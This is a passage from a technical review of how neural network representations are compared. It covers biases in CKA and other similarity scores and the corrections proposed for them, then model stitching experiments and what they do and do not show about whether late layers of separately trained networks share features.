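Here λᵢ is the variance in direction i. D equals the number of units if all directions vary equally, and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that in trained networks D is far smaller than the number of units. A layer of 16,384 units with a D of 100 would have a chance score of 0.01. Kornblith and colleagues' comparison with untrained networks also suggests that width was not the main cause of the high early scores, since comparing trained with untrained layers of the same width gave much lower scores.

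Murphy and colleagues found a false trend over depth in real data. They compared the layers of ResNet-18 with brain scans of people who had looked at the same 720 images. Ordinary CKA rose from early layers to late ones, and it still rose after they shuffled the brain data so that the network's response to one image was compared with the brain's response to another. The rise therefore had little to do with what the images showed. It was also the opposite of the decline with depth between separately trained networks.

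### Correcting for chance agreement

Unbiased CKA removes the inflation by leaving out the diagonals of the tables of image pairs that CKA compares and adjusting the centring to match. Each diagonal entry is an image's dot product with itself, which is large and positive in any layer, so two diagonals match even if nothing else does. For the random layers above, each diagonal entry is about d, and the n products of matching entries add up to about nd², which is the whole numerator. When Murphy and colleagues compared random matrices for 1,024 images and between 10 and 250,000 units, unbiased CKA stayed near zero while ordinary CKA climbed. In the brain data, unbiased CKA was zero after shuffling. With the correct pairing, early visual areas matched early layers best, and later areas matched later layers best.

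Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any score with a known maximum. For a maximum of 1, it has four steps:

1. Compute the score m for the two layers.
2. Shuffle the order of the images in one layer only and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times with different shuffles.
3. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (m − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if m is below τ.

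Shuffling breaks the link between the two layers without changing their widths or the geometry within each one. The shuffled scores therefore show how much agreement those two layers would have by chance. Step 4 also corrects the inflation of genuine agreement. If τ is d/(n + d), applying step 4 to the measured score in the formula above gives exactly s.

In tests on random data with 128 to 4,096 images and 128 to 2,048 units, calibrated scores stayed at zero where raw scores did not. Calibrated CKA also closely matched unbiased CKA. In pretrained vision transformers, with the number of images fixed at 1,024, the threshold rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88), so the bias is present in real activations too.

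Procrustes scores also rise with width when researchers fit and score the rotation on the same images. Scores that only count shared nearest neighbours mostly avoid this problem. If each of n images has k neighbours, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 images.

Chance agreement can account for much of a published trend. Earlier work had reported that image and language networks become more alike as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of networks and measured how closely each similarity score tracked the language network's ability. Calibrating the scores for chance reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but only from 0.85 to 0.84 for nearest neighbours. All 204 pairs still agreed more than chance would predict. The result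 does not show how similarity changes with depth, because the trend was across networks of different size and ability, and the score for each pair was the best over all combinations of layers.

Choosing the best combination adds another bias, because the highest of many chance scores exceeds a typical one. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess is at most proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of combinations. To correct for it, they apply the same shuffle to every layer of one network, record the best shuffled score, and repeat. A curve that compares each layer with its counterpart involves no such choice. If a researcher reports each layer's best match in the other network, every point is a maximum over the same number of candidates, so this bias should raise the curve without tilting it much.

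### Agreement inherited from the pixels

Shuffling corrects for chance, but two networks can also agree because they receive the same photographs. If two images have similar pixels, even random filters respond to them in similar ways. Consider two layers of d random linear filters that have learned nothing. Their CKA with unlimited images is about

d / (d + D)

where D is now the effective number of directions in which the images themselves vary. Photographs differ a great deal in a few respects, such as overall brightness. If D were 10, two layers of 64 random filters would score 0.86.

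Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed this effect in the first layer of ResNet-18. They made two effectively random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a pretrained one, and CKA between them was 0.99. CKA was only 0.95 between the pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, although those two should have far more in common.

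To correct for the shared input, they made a table K⁰ of the similarities between the images' pixels and subtracted as much of it as possible from each layer's table K:

K′ = K − αK⁰

The number α is chosen to minimize the remainder. A technical step then makes K′ a valid input for CKA. Comparing the corrected tables now gives a score of 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

This illustration used only 20 images, so width may have contributed to the high scores. With 20 images and 64 independent units, chance alone would give a score of 0.76. The correction may also have removed some of the width bias, since the pixel table, like the others, has a large diagonal.

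Gröger and colleagues ran a test that seems to contradict this one. They fed the same inputs to unrelated random networks, and calibrated CKA was zero, probably because the inputs were random noise, not photographs. Noise has no dominant directions, so D can be large enough to make d/(d + D) very small.

Early layers follow the pixels most closely, so the shared input probably inflates their agreement most and makes the decline look steeper than it is. It could account for the whole decline if early layers agreed only because they follow the pixels, and later layers followed them less and less. Cui and colleagues tested whether training made networks more similar than the shared input alone would. They compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 50 trained on CIFAR-10, block by block, using the CIFAR-10 test images. Their baseline was the agreement among 50 random networks, which they made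 either by adding very strong noise to the ImageNet network's weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer. The table gives the share of the 50 trained pairs that scored above the baseline's 95% range.

| Block | CKA, noise baseline | CKA, shuffled-weight baseline | Corrected CKA, noise baseline | Corrected CKA, shuffled-weight baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
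| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After correction, every trained pair was clearly more similar than the random pairs in the first four blocks. The early layers of these networks are therefore similar partly because of what they learned, not just because of the pixels. From block 5 on, hardly any trained pair was clearly more similar than the random ones. Cui and colleagues suggest that the later layers differ because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes.

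The later blocks may still have much in common, because a pair can fail this test when the baseline is high. In the last three blocks, the trained pairs scored lower than the random ones. Random networks may sort images by crude properties such as brightness, which a trained network learns to ignore. If so, they are a poor baseline for late layers. When Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla compared networks with the same task, training raised agreement in the later layers far above that of untrained networks.

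The result for block 5 also depends on the correction. When Cui and colleagues subtracted the previous layer's table instead of the pixel table, 78% of the pairs in that block beat the shuffled-weight baseline, but none beat the noise baseline. In block 8, 18% beat the noise baseline and 12% beat the shuffled-weight baseline.

The test did not include pairs trained on the same dataset, so it cannot separate the effect of the classes from that of the random initial weights. Cui and colleagues also compared five ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. With the correction, each layer was still most similar to the corresponding layer in the other networks, so shared input does not fully explain the similarity between separately trained networks.

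### A few images or directions

CKA adds up squared numbers, so a single unusual image can dominate the score. Davari and colleagues worked out what happens if two layers are identical except for one image, which lies very far from the others in the second layer. As that distance grows, CKA approaches

‖x‖²/M · √D / (n − 1)

where x is the image's position in the first layer, measured from the average of all images, M is the average of ‖x‖² over the images, and D is the effective number of directions. With 10,000 images, a D of 100 and an image of typical size, the score falls from 1 to 0.001, although the layers agree on 9,999 images.

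Moving a whole class of images can also lower CKA. Suppose the difference between two equally large classes accounts for 10% of a layer's variance, and D is 25. If a second network has the same layer but places one class much further away, Davari and colleagues' formula gives a CKA of 0.1 × √25 = 0.5. They prove that this shift can leave the boundary between the classes and the margins around it unchanged, so the same linear classifier would work for both layers. Late layers tend to push classes apart, and two networks may do so to different degrees. CKA could therefore fall in late layers even though the difference hardly affects what the next layer can use, which stitching experiments test directly.

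Outliers can also raise the score. If the same few images dominate both layers, their entries dominate both tables, and CKA is high however the other images are arranged. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that a few dominant images with similar characteristics made long runs of later layers within large networks look almost identical to one another. This pattern is called block structure. Between two separately trained networks, the effect would depend on whether the same images dominate in both. It could hide a decline or create one, mostly in the late layers of large networks.

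Outliers are unlikely to explain the whole decline, because Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla obtained nearly the same curves with rank correlations.

CKA's insensitivity to directions with little variance can matter in practice. Davari and colleagues report that *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) showed that removing such directions from a layer can leave CKA almost unchanged even when a linear probe becomes significantly less accurate. The problem is probably worst in late layers, where a few directions that separate the classes can hold most of the variance, so the bias would again hide a decline.

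### Too few images to fit the alignment

Calculating regression and Procrustes scores on held-out images keeps wide layers from looking too similar. But it can make them look too different, because a map with many weights also fits accidental patterns that the held-out images do not share.

Standard regression theory gives the size of this effect in a simple case. Suppose an ordinary linear regression predicts one network's units from d units of the other, using m images for fitting. If R² is the share of variance that the best possible linear map would explain, and the activations follow a normal distribution, the expected score on new images is about

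held-out R² ≈ 1 − (1 − R²) · (m − 1)/(m − d − 1)

If the true R² were 0.5 in every layer, fitting on 4,000 images would give a held-out score of 0.49 for 64 units, 0.43 for 512 and −0.02 for 2,048. The curve would fall steeply even though the agreement is constant. With 40,000 images, the score for 2,048 units would be 0.47, close to the true value. Procrustes should be less vulnerable because it cannot stretch or mix directions freely, but its number of adjustable values still grows with the number of units, from 2,016 for a rotation of 64 units to 130,816 for 512.

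This flaw is inferred from a calculation and has not been measured in the published curves. The best evidence that overfitting does not explain the decline is that the decline also appears in vision transformers, where the class token has the same number of units in every block, so the number of weights to fit does not change with depth. Constant width also makes the width bias an unlikely explanation there, though D can still vary from block to block.

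Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) showed in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that CKA and CCA underestimate similarity when researchers record too few of a layer's units. In a small sample of units, the main directions of variation no longer line up with those of the full layer. They focused mainly on brain recordings but confirmed the effect in ResNet-18 activations.

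Reading each channel of a convolutional layer only at its centre may also distort the measured decline in scores with depth. Early feature maps have more positions than late ones, so this method leaves out a larger share of the early layers' responses. If that lowers the early scores most, the decline looks smaller than it is.

### Units without a counterpart

Soft matching requires every unit to be matched to units in the other network, even if it has no counterpart there. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) relax this requirement in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*. They require only a fraction of the total weight to be matched, so some or all of a unit's weight can stay unmatched. They try many fractions and choose the one at which the cost of matching additional units starts to rise sharply.

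One test of the method used an artificial layer of 100 units. Candidate A contained counterparts of all 100 units plus 60 units of noise. Candidate B had 100 units, of which 80 had counterparts in the artificial layer. Ordinary soft matching gave A 0.34 and B 0.42, so the layer that shared less got the higher score. Partial matching scored A higher, at 0.72 to B's 0.65.

Unit-matching curves could fall with depth because later layers contain more units with no counterpart, or because all their units might match less closely. Kapoor and colleagues compared two ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet from different starts by generating the image that excites each unit most. The images from the two networks were nearly identical for the best-matched tenth of the units and clearly different for the worst-matched tenth. A random rotation lowered the score for the full set of units, and it also lowered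 the score for the best-matched units in every convolutional layer.

The partial score is an average over the remaining matches, so leaving out the worst ones always raises it. If researchers leave out more units in late layers than in early ones, the curve can flatten without any change in how much the networks share. They therefore have to report the fraction of matched units alongside the score.

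Networks might also share features that no single unit represents. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has units by using each unit for several of them. Suppose a layer in one network has the units f₁ + f₃ and f₂, and a layer in another has f₁ and f₂ + f₃, where the three features are uncorrelated and vary equally. Both layers contain all three features, yet no linear map turns one layer into the other, and matching their units gives an average correlation of only 0.71.

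Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) propose in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that the way networks pack several features into one unit distorts both matching and regression scores. If later layers pack more features into each unit, part of their divergence would come from how they arrange features, not from which features they have. It is a conjecture that later layers do this. Even if they do, the difference in arrangement would be real and would matter to any layer after them that reads the features linearly.

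### The choice of test images

Every similarity score describes two networks on a particular set of images. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA for all pairs of 64 vision networks on 23 datasets. Some pairs were much more alike on one dataset than on another. Similarities varied most across datasets among networks trained with class labels and were more consistent among self-supervised ones.

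Scores varied little between datasets for pairs with a very high or very low average score, and varied most for pairs in the middle. Ciernik and colleagues used only features from the end of each network. If the pattern also holds within networks, scores should be stable for early layers, which agree closely, and depend more on the choice of images for late layers, which are less similar. This would fit the results on sketches, silhouettes and other altered photographs, where agreement fell mainly in late layers. The choice of images could therefore considerably change how steeply agreement declines with depth, but it did not create the decline, which also appeared on ordinary photographs of the kind the networks had trained on.

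### The decline after correction

None of the studies cited here corrects for chance agreement, shared input and outliers together in a full layer-by-layer curve for networks trained on the same task. Cui and colleagues' table comes closest, but it compares networks trained on different datasets and shows how many pairs beat a baseline, not how strongly they agree. A better test would use several runs on each of two tasks, many more images than units, and an unbiased score with the pixel similarities removed. For now, the evidence that the decline is real comes from separate checks, and we don't know how steep the decline is.

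| Source of bias | Likely effect on the curve over depth | Does the decline survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Width, one unit per channel | Hides a decline where channels increase with depth | Yes, and correction should make it steeper |
| Width, every position counted | Can create a decline, because early layers are wider | Probably; trained and untrained layers of equal width score much lower |
| Choosing the best layer pair | Raises the curve with little tilt | Yes; comparing corresponding layers avoids the bias |
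| Shared input | Inflates early agreement and exaggerates the decline | Yes for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks, with a sharp change after block 4; no corrected curve for two runs of one task |
| Outlying images or shifted classes | Can hide or create a decline, mainly in late layers | Probably; rank correlations give nearly the same curves |
| Insensitivity to small directions | Hides differences, probably most in late layers | Yes, and the true decline may be larger |
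| Too few images for held-out fitting | Can create a decline where width grows | Probably; agreement also falls in transformers of constant width |
| Too few units measured | Lowers scores, probably most in early layers | Yes, and the true decline may be larger |
| Forced matching of all units | Lowers matching scores; effect on the slope unknown | Open for unit matching, but other scores also decline |
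| Several features per unit | Could create a decline in matching and regression scores | Open |
| Choice of test images | Changes the steepness, mainly through late layers | Yes on familiar photographs, and it is larger on altered ones |

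## Joining the front of one network to the back of another

Late layers of separately trained networks seem to differ more than early ones, but the difference may have no practical effect, because the layers above may not depend on it. Stitching tests this by running the upper layers of one network on the features of another.

### How stitching works

Stitching network A to network B after layer n takes four steps:

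1. Keep layers 1 to n of A (the front) and layers n + 1 onwards of B (the back), and freeze both.
2. Insert a small connecting layer between them. In convolutional networks this is usually a 1×1 convolution, which turns A's channels Xⱼ into new channels Yᵢ = Σⱼ MᵢⱼXⱼ + bᵢ at every position in the image.
3. Train only M and b, usually on B's task.
4. Test the stitched network on new images. The penalty is its error minus B's own error.

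Joining two networks requires a connecting layer because their channels have no shared order. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* and found that joining two networks without this layer gave an error above 99% on ImageNet.

A similarity score such as CKA compares how two layers arrange the same images, whereas stitching tests whether B's back can use what A's front computes. The two methods can give different results. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) give the example of adding 1,000 channels of random noise to a layer, which lowers CKA even though a connecting layer can filter out the noise. CKA can also be close to 1 when the layers differ in a small feature that B's back relies on, and the stitched network may do badly as a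 result. The result of stitching also depends on direction, since A's front may work with B's back even if B's front does not work with A's back.

The back of a stitched network keeps weights that already work well with B's features, unlike the upper layers of a transfer network (AnB), which are retrained. Stitching therefore avoids the retraining difficulty that the selffer networks revealed. Retraining many layers can also hide differences between the frozen layers below them. When Bansal and colleagues froze the first layers of an untrained 164-layer ResNet and trained the rest, the network could perform as well as one whose first layers had been trained.

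### Two runs of the same task

Bansal and colleagues stitched pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. The networks included ResNets of several sizes and a vision transformer, and the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. On ImageNet, they joined the fronts of ResNet-50s trained without labels to the back of one trained with labels, and the penalty was at most about 5 points. For a similar pair on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues concluded that successful networks learn nearly equivalent representations.

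A control experiment used the front of an untrained network. The penalty was high in late layers, so the connecting layer could not learn the task by itself there. The penalty was low in early layers, so a successful stitch there is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same features.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) also found that networks trained on the same task stitch well. In ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10, the worst place to join them was after the first convolution, where the stitched network kept 80% of B's accuracy. Similarity scores are usually highest in early layers, so one would have expected joins there to work best.

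The number of channels may explain this. The first layer of ResNet-20 has 16 channels, so a connecting layer there has only 272 adjustable numbers. At the end of a ResNet-50, with 2,048 channels, it would have about 4.2 million. Wider versions of ResNet-20 did stitch better. Late layers may therefore have an advantage in stitching that is unrelated to how similar they are.

Csiszárik and colleagues also joined a ResNet to itself, starting with a connecting layer that changed nothing. They then trained this layer to lower the CKA between its output and the original activations while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy, so a drop of this size can be harmless. But it also means that B's back can work well with input quite unlike what it normally receives, which is a problem for using stitching to measure similarity.

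### Different tasks

Lenc and Vedaldi took the back of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which had an error of 43% when complete. They joined it to the fronts of three similar networks, trained on ImageNet, on Places (a collection of scene photographs) or on a mixture of both. They trained and tested the stitched networks on ImageNet. The errors were as follows:

| Joined after convolutional layer | Front trained on ImageNet | Front trained on both | Front trained on Places |
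|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The ImageNet front is a useful control because its errors include those caused by joining two separately trained networks. Changing the front's training data from ImageNet to Places added 0, 1, 4, 8 and 15 points to the error at layers 1 to 5. These figures come from single networks with slightly different designs, so the small differences are uncertain, but the growth with depth is clear. The front trained on both collections did almost as well as the ImageNet one, so features for scenes and objects can coexist in the same layers.

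Csiszárik and colleagues ran a similar test with Inception V1 networks. B was trained to answer 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset. A was trained either on the same task from a different random start or on ImageNet classification. The researchers fitted the connecting layer in two ways. Task training adjusts it so that the joined network gives the same answers as B. Direct matching adjusts it to reproduce B's own activations where the two networks join, without using the answers.

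The stitched networks kept at least 93% of B's accuracy in every case, but always giving the more common answer to each question already achieves 87.6% of B's accuracy. The table therefore shows the share of B's advantage over this strategy that the stitched networks kept, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Joined after module | CelebA front, task training | ImageNet front, task training | CelebA front, direct matching | ImageNet front, direct matching |
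|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a (early) | 99% | 98% | 96% | 82% |
| 4a | 99% | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| 4d | 99% | 87% | 90% | 47% |
| 5b (last) | 101% | 76% | 99% | 64% |

With task training, the gap between the two fronts grows from 1 point to 25. With direct matching, the gap is less regular but still much larger in the later modules. Two runs of the same task, by contrast, are as compatible in the last module as in the first.

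### Inputs that B never produces

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets joined this way could be highly accurate even when the front ended at a late layer and the back began at a much earlier one. The back then received features far more processed than those it had learned to use. They suspected that the connecting layer was finding different features that led to the same answers, rather than recreating the features the back usually received.

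Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested task-trained stitching as a similarity measure on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. They first joined layers within a single network. A sensible measure should rate each layer as most similar to itself, but stitching did so for only 64% of ResNet layers and 24% of transformer layers. Between two ResNets, it identified the corresponding layer 35% of the time, compared with 96% for CKA and 12.5% for guessing.

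They then trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detector could separate the connecting layer's output from B's normal activations almost perfectly. The output looked normal mainly when an early layer was joined to itself or to its counterpart. In the late layers of the ResNets, it was often abnormal even when corresponding layers were joined. The low penalties in late layers are therefore weak evidence that two networks compute the same features there.

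The geometry of late layers helps explain how this can happen. Suppose neural collapse is complete in A's layer, so each of the ten classes is a single point and the points are all equally far apart. A linear map plus a constant can move these ten points to any ten places, just as it can move the three corners of a triangle to any three. The connecting layer can therefore send each class to any activations that make B's back give the right answer, even if B has nothing in common with A except the number of classes.

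### Networks that use different cues

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built pairs of networks known to use different information. One network learned to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it had to rely on shape. Another learned to name the colour of plain patches. The researchers joined the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network and trained the connecting layer on digits whose background colour always matched the class. Whichever layer they joined the networks at, the joined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

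The colour network's front might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a back trained on grey digits, then trained and tested the connecting layer only on colour patches, which contained no digits. The stitched network still reached 100% accuracy at every layer.

Smith and colleagues replaced the front network with random vectors grouped into clusters, one per class, and joined these to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Accuracy was about 4% when the vectors were fed in before the second block, 97% before the third and 100% from the fourth on. In a similar test with digits, making the clusters noisier and harder to separate lowered accuracy. Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching succeeds largely because the classes form separate clusters, whatever information the front network used to separate them.

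They also joined the front of an ImageNet network to the back of a network that recognises birdsong from pictures of the sound. The stitched network had to sort photographs from ten ImageNet classes, using the birdsong network's ten outputs as labels. Its accuracy was 15% when they joined the networks before the first block, 46% before the fourth and 88% before the final classifier. If this accuracy measured generality, the last layers would be the most general.

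This is because the test used the task the front network was trained on. The late layers of the ImageNet network had already separated the ten classes, so the birdsong network had little left to do. Lenc and Vedaldi tested on the back network's task, and their Places front had never learned to separate ImageNet's classes, so this objection applies much less to their result. It applies fully when both networks were trained on the same task, as in most of Bansal and colleagues' tests.

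### What alignment guarantees

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, proved two results about stitching with a linear connecting layer. One concerns the last hidden layer, where B's back is just a matrix of output weights, W_B. If h is A's last hidden layer, the stitched network computes

output = W_B · M · h

If no row of B's output weight matrix W_B is a weighted sum of the others, some stitching matrix M makes W_B·M equal A's output weights. The stitched network then gives exactly A's answers, so it can match A's error whatever B has learned. Stitching at this layer is the same as fitting a linear probe to A, so it cannot be used to test whether the two networks have similar features.

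The other result applies when the back has several layers. It can be rearranged as

√R_stitched ≤ √R_B + κ√m

R_stitched and R_B are the average squared errors of the stitched network and B. The misalignment m is the average squared error left after predicting B's activations from A's with the best linear map. Like CKA, it depends on how well the two layers' directions of variation overlap, but it weights those directions only by their variance in B. The constant κ is the largest factor by which the back of B can magnify a difference in its input.

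For example, suppose R_B is 0.04 and m is 0.01. If κ is 1, the stitched error is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. If κ is 10, the limit is 1.44, which guarantees very little. A back with many layers can have a large κ, because each layer can magnify the difference. The guarantee may therefore be weakest when the networks are joined at an early layer.

Good alignment thus guarantees a successful stitch if κ is not too large, but the converse does not hold. This agrees with the experiments in which networks stitched well despite low CKA, and with the results with clustered noise.

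### Stricter tests

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, because a connecting layer fitted without labels is not optimized to produce whatever inputs make B classify correctly. In their tests, direct matching always rated a layer as most similar to itself. When it gave high accuracy, the back of B was receiving normal-looking activations. Between two ResNets, it identified the corresponding layer 66% of the time, more often than task training did but much less often than CKA.

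Direct matching can be too strict, however. It treats all errors in B's activations as equally important, although some may change B's output a lot and others hardly at all. Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching failed badly at several layers where task training worked well. Failure with direct matching is therefore harder to interpret than success, which is good evidence of compatibility.

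Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, reply to Smith and colleagues with a test that depends on what A's front ignores:

1. For each training image x, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until A's layer n responds almost exactly as it does to x. Call the result x′.
2. Train the connecting layer on the new images, with B's own response to x′ as the target.
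3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If A uses only colour, x′ will have the right colour but need not contain a digit. A network that relies on shape will respond quite differently to x′ and x, so the connecting layer learns the wrong targets and the stitched network does badly on ordinary images. With ResNet-18s, this test distinguished networks that used different cues. It also showed that ordinary networks and those trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images were less alike than earlier stitching had suggested.

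A low score is still ambiguous, because the new images start as noise and may be unlike anything B was trained on. B might respond strangely to them even if it normally uses the same cues as A.

### Whether late differences affect function

Differences between two runs of the same task seem to matter little for that task, even in late layers. The low penalties with task training are weak evidence for this. The direct-matching results on faces are stronger evidence, because the connecting layer was fitted without the answers and the stitched network still kept 99% of B's advantage at the last module. However, these results come from a single design and dataset, and direct matching was less reliable in the ResNets.

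Differences between tasks matter more, and their effect grows with depth. Balogh and Jelasity accept that when task-trained stitching fails, the failure can be evidence against similarity. Smith and colleagues object that training may have missed a good connecting layer. This is unlikely to explain the Places result, because the same procedure worked much better with an ImageNet front. The method's biases also don't easily explain why the penalty grows with depth, since late layers are wider, which gives the connecting layer more freedom and should make stitching easier.

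Two late layers that are interchangeable on one task may not be interchangeable on another. Suppose network A recognises cars by their headlights and network B by their wheels. A connecting layer can turn A's headlight signal into the wheel signal that the back of B uses, and the stitched network will recognise any car that shows both. It will fail on a photograph that shows only the wheels, even though B alone would have recognised the car. Late layers of separately trained networks agree less on sketches and silhouettes than on ordinary photographs, so differences that are harmless on photographs could matter on these images. Researchers could check this by fitting the connecting layer on ordinary photographs and testing the stitched network on sketches and silhouettes.
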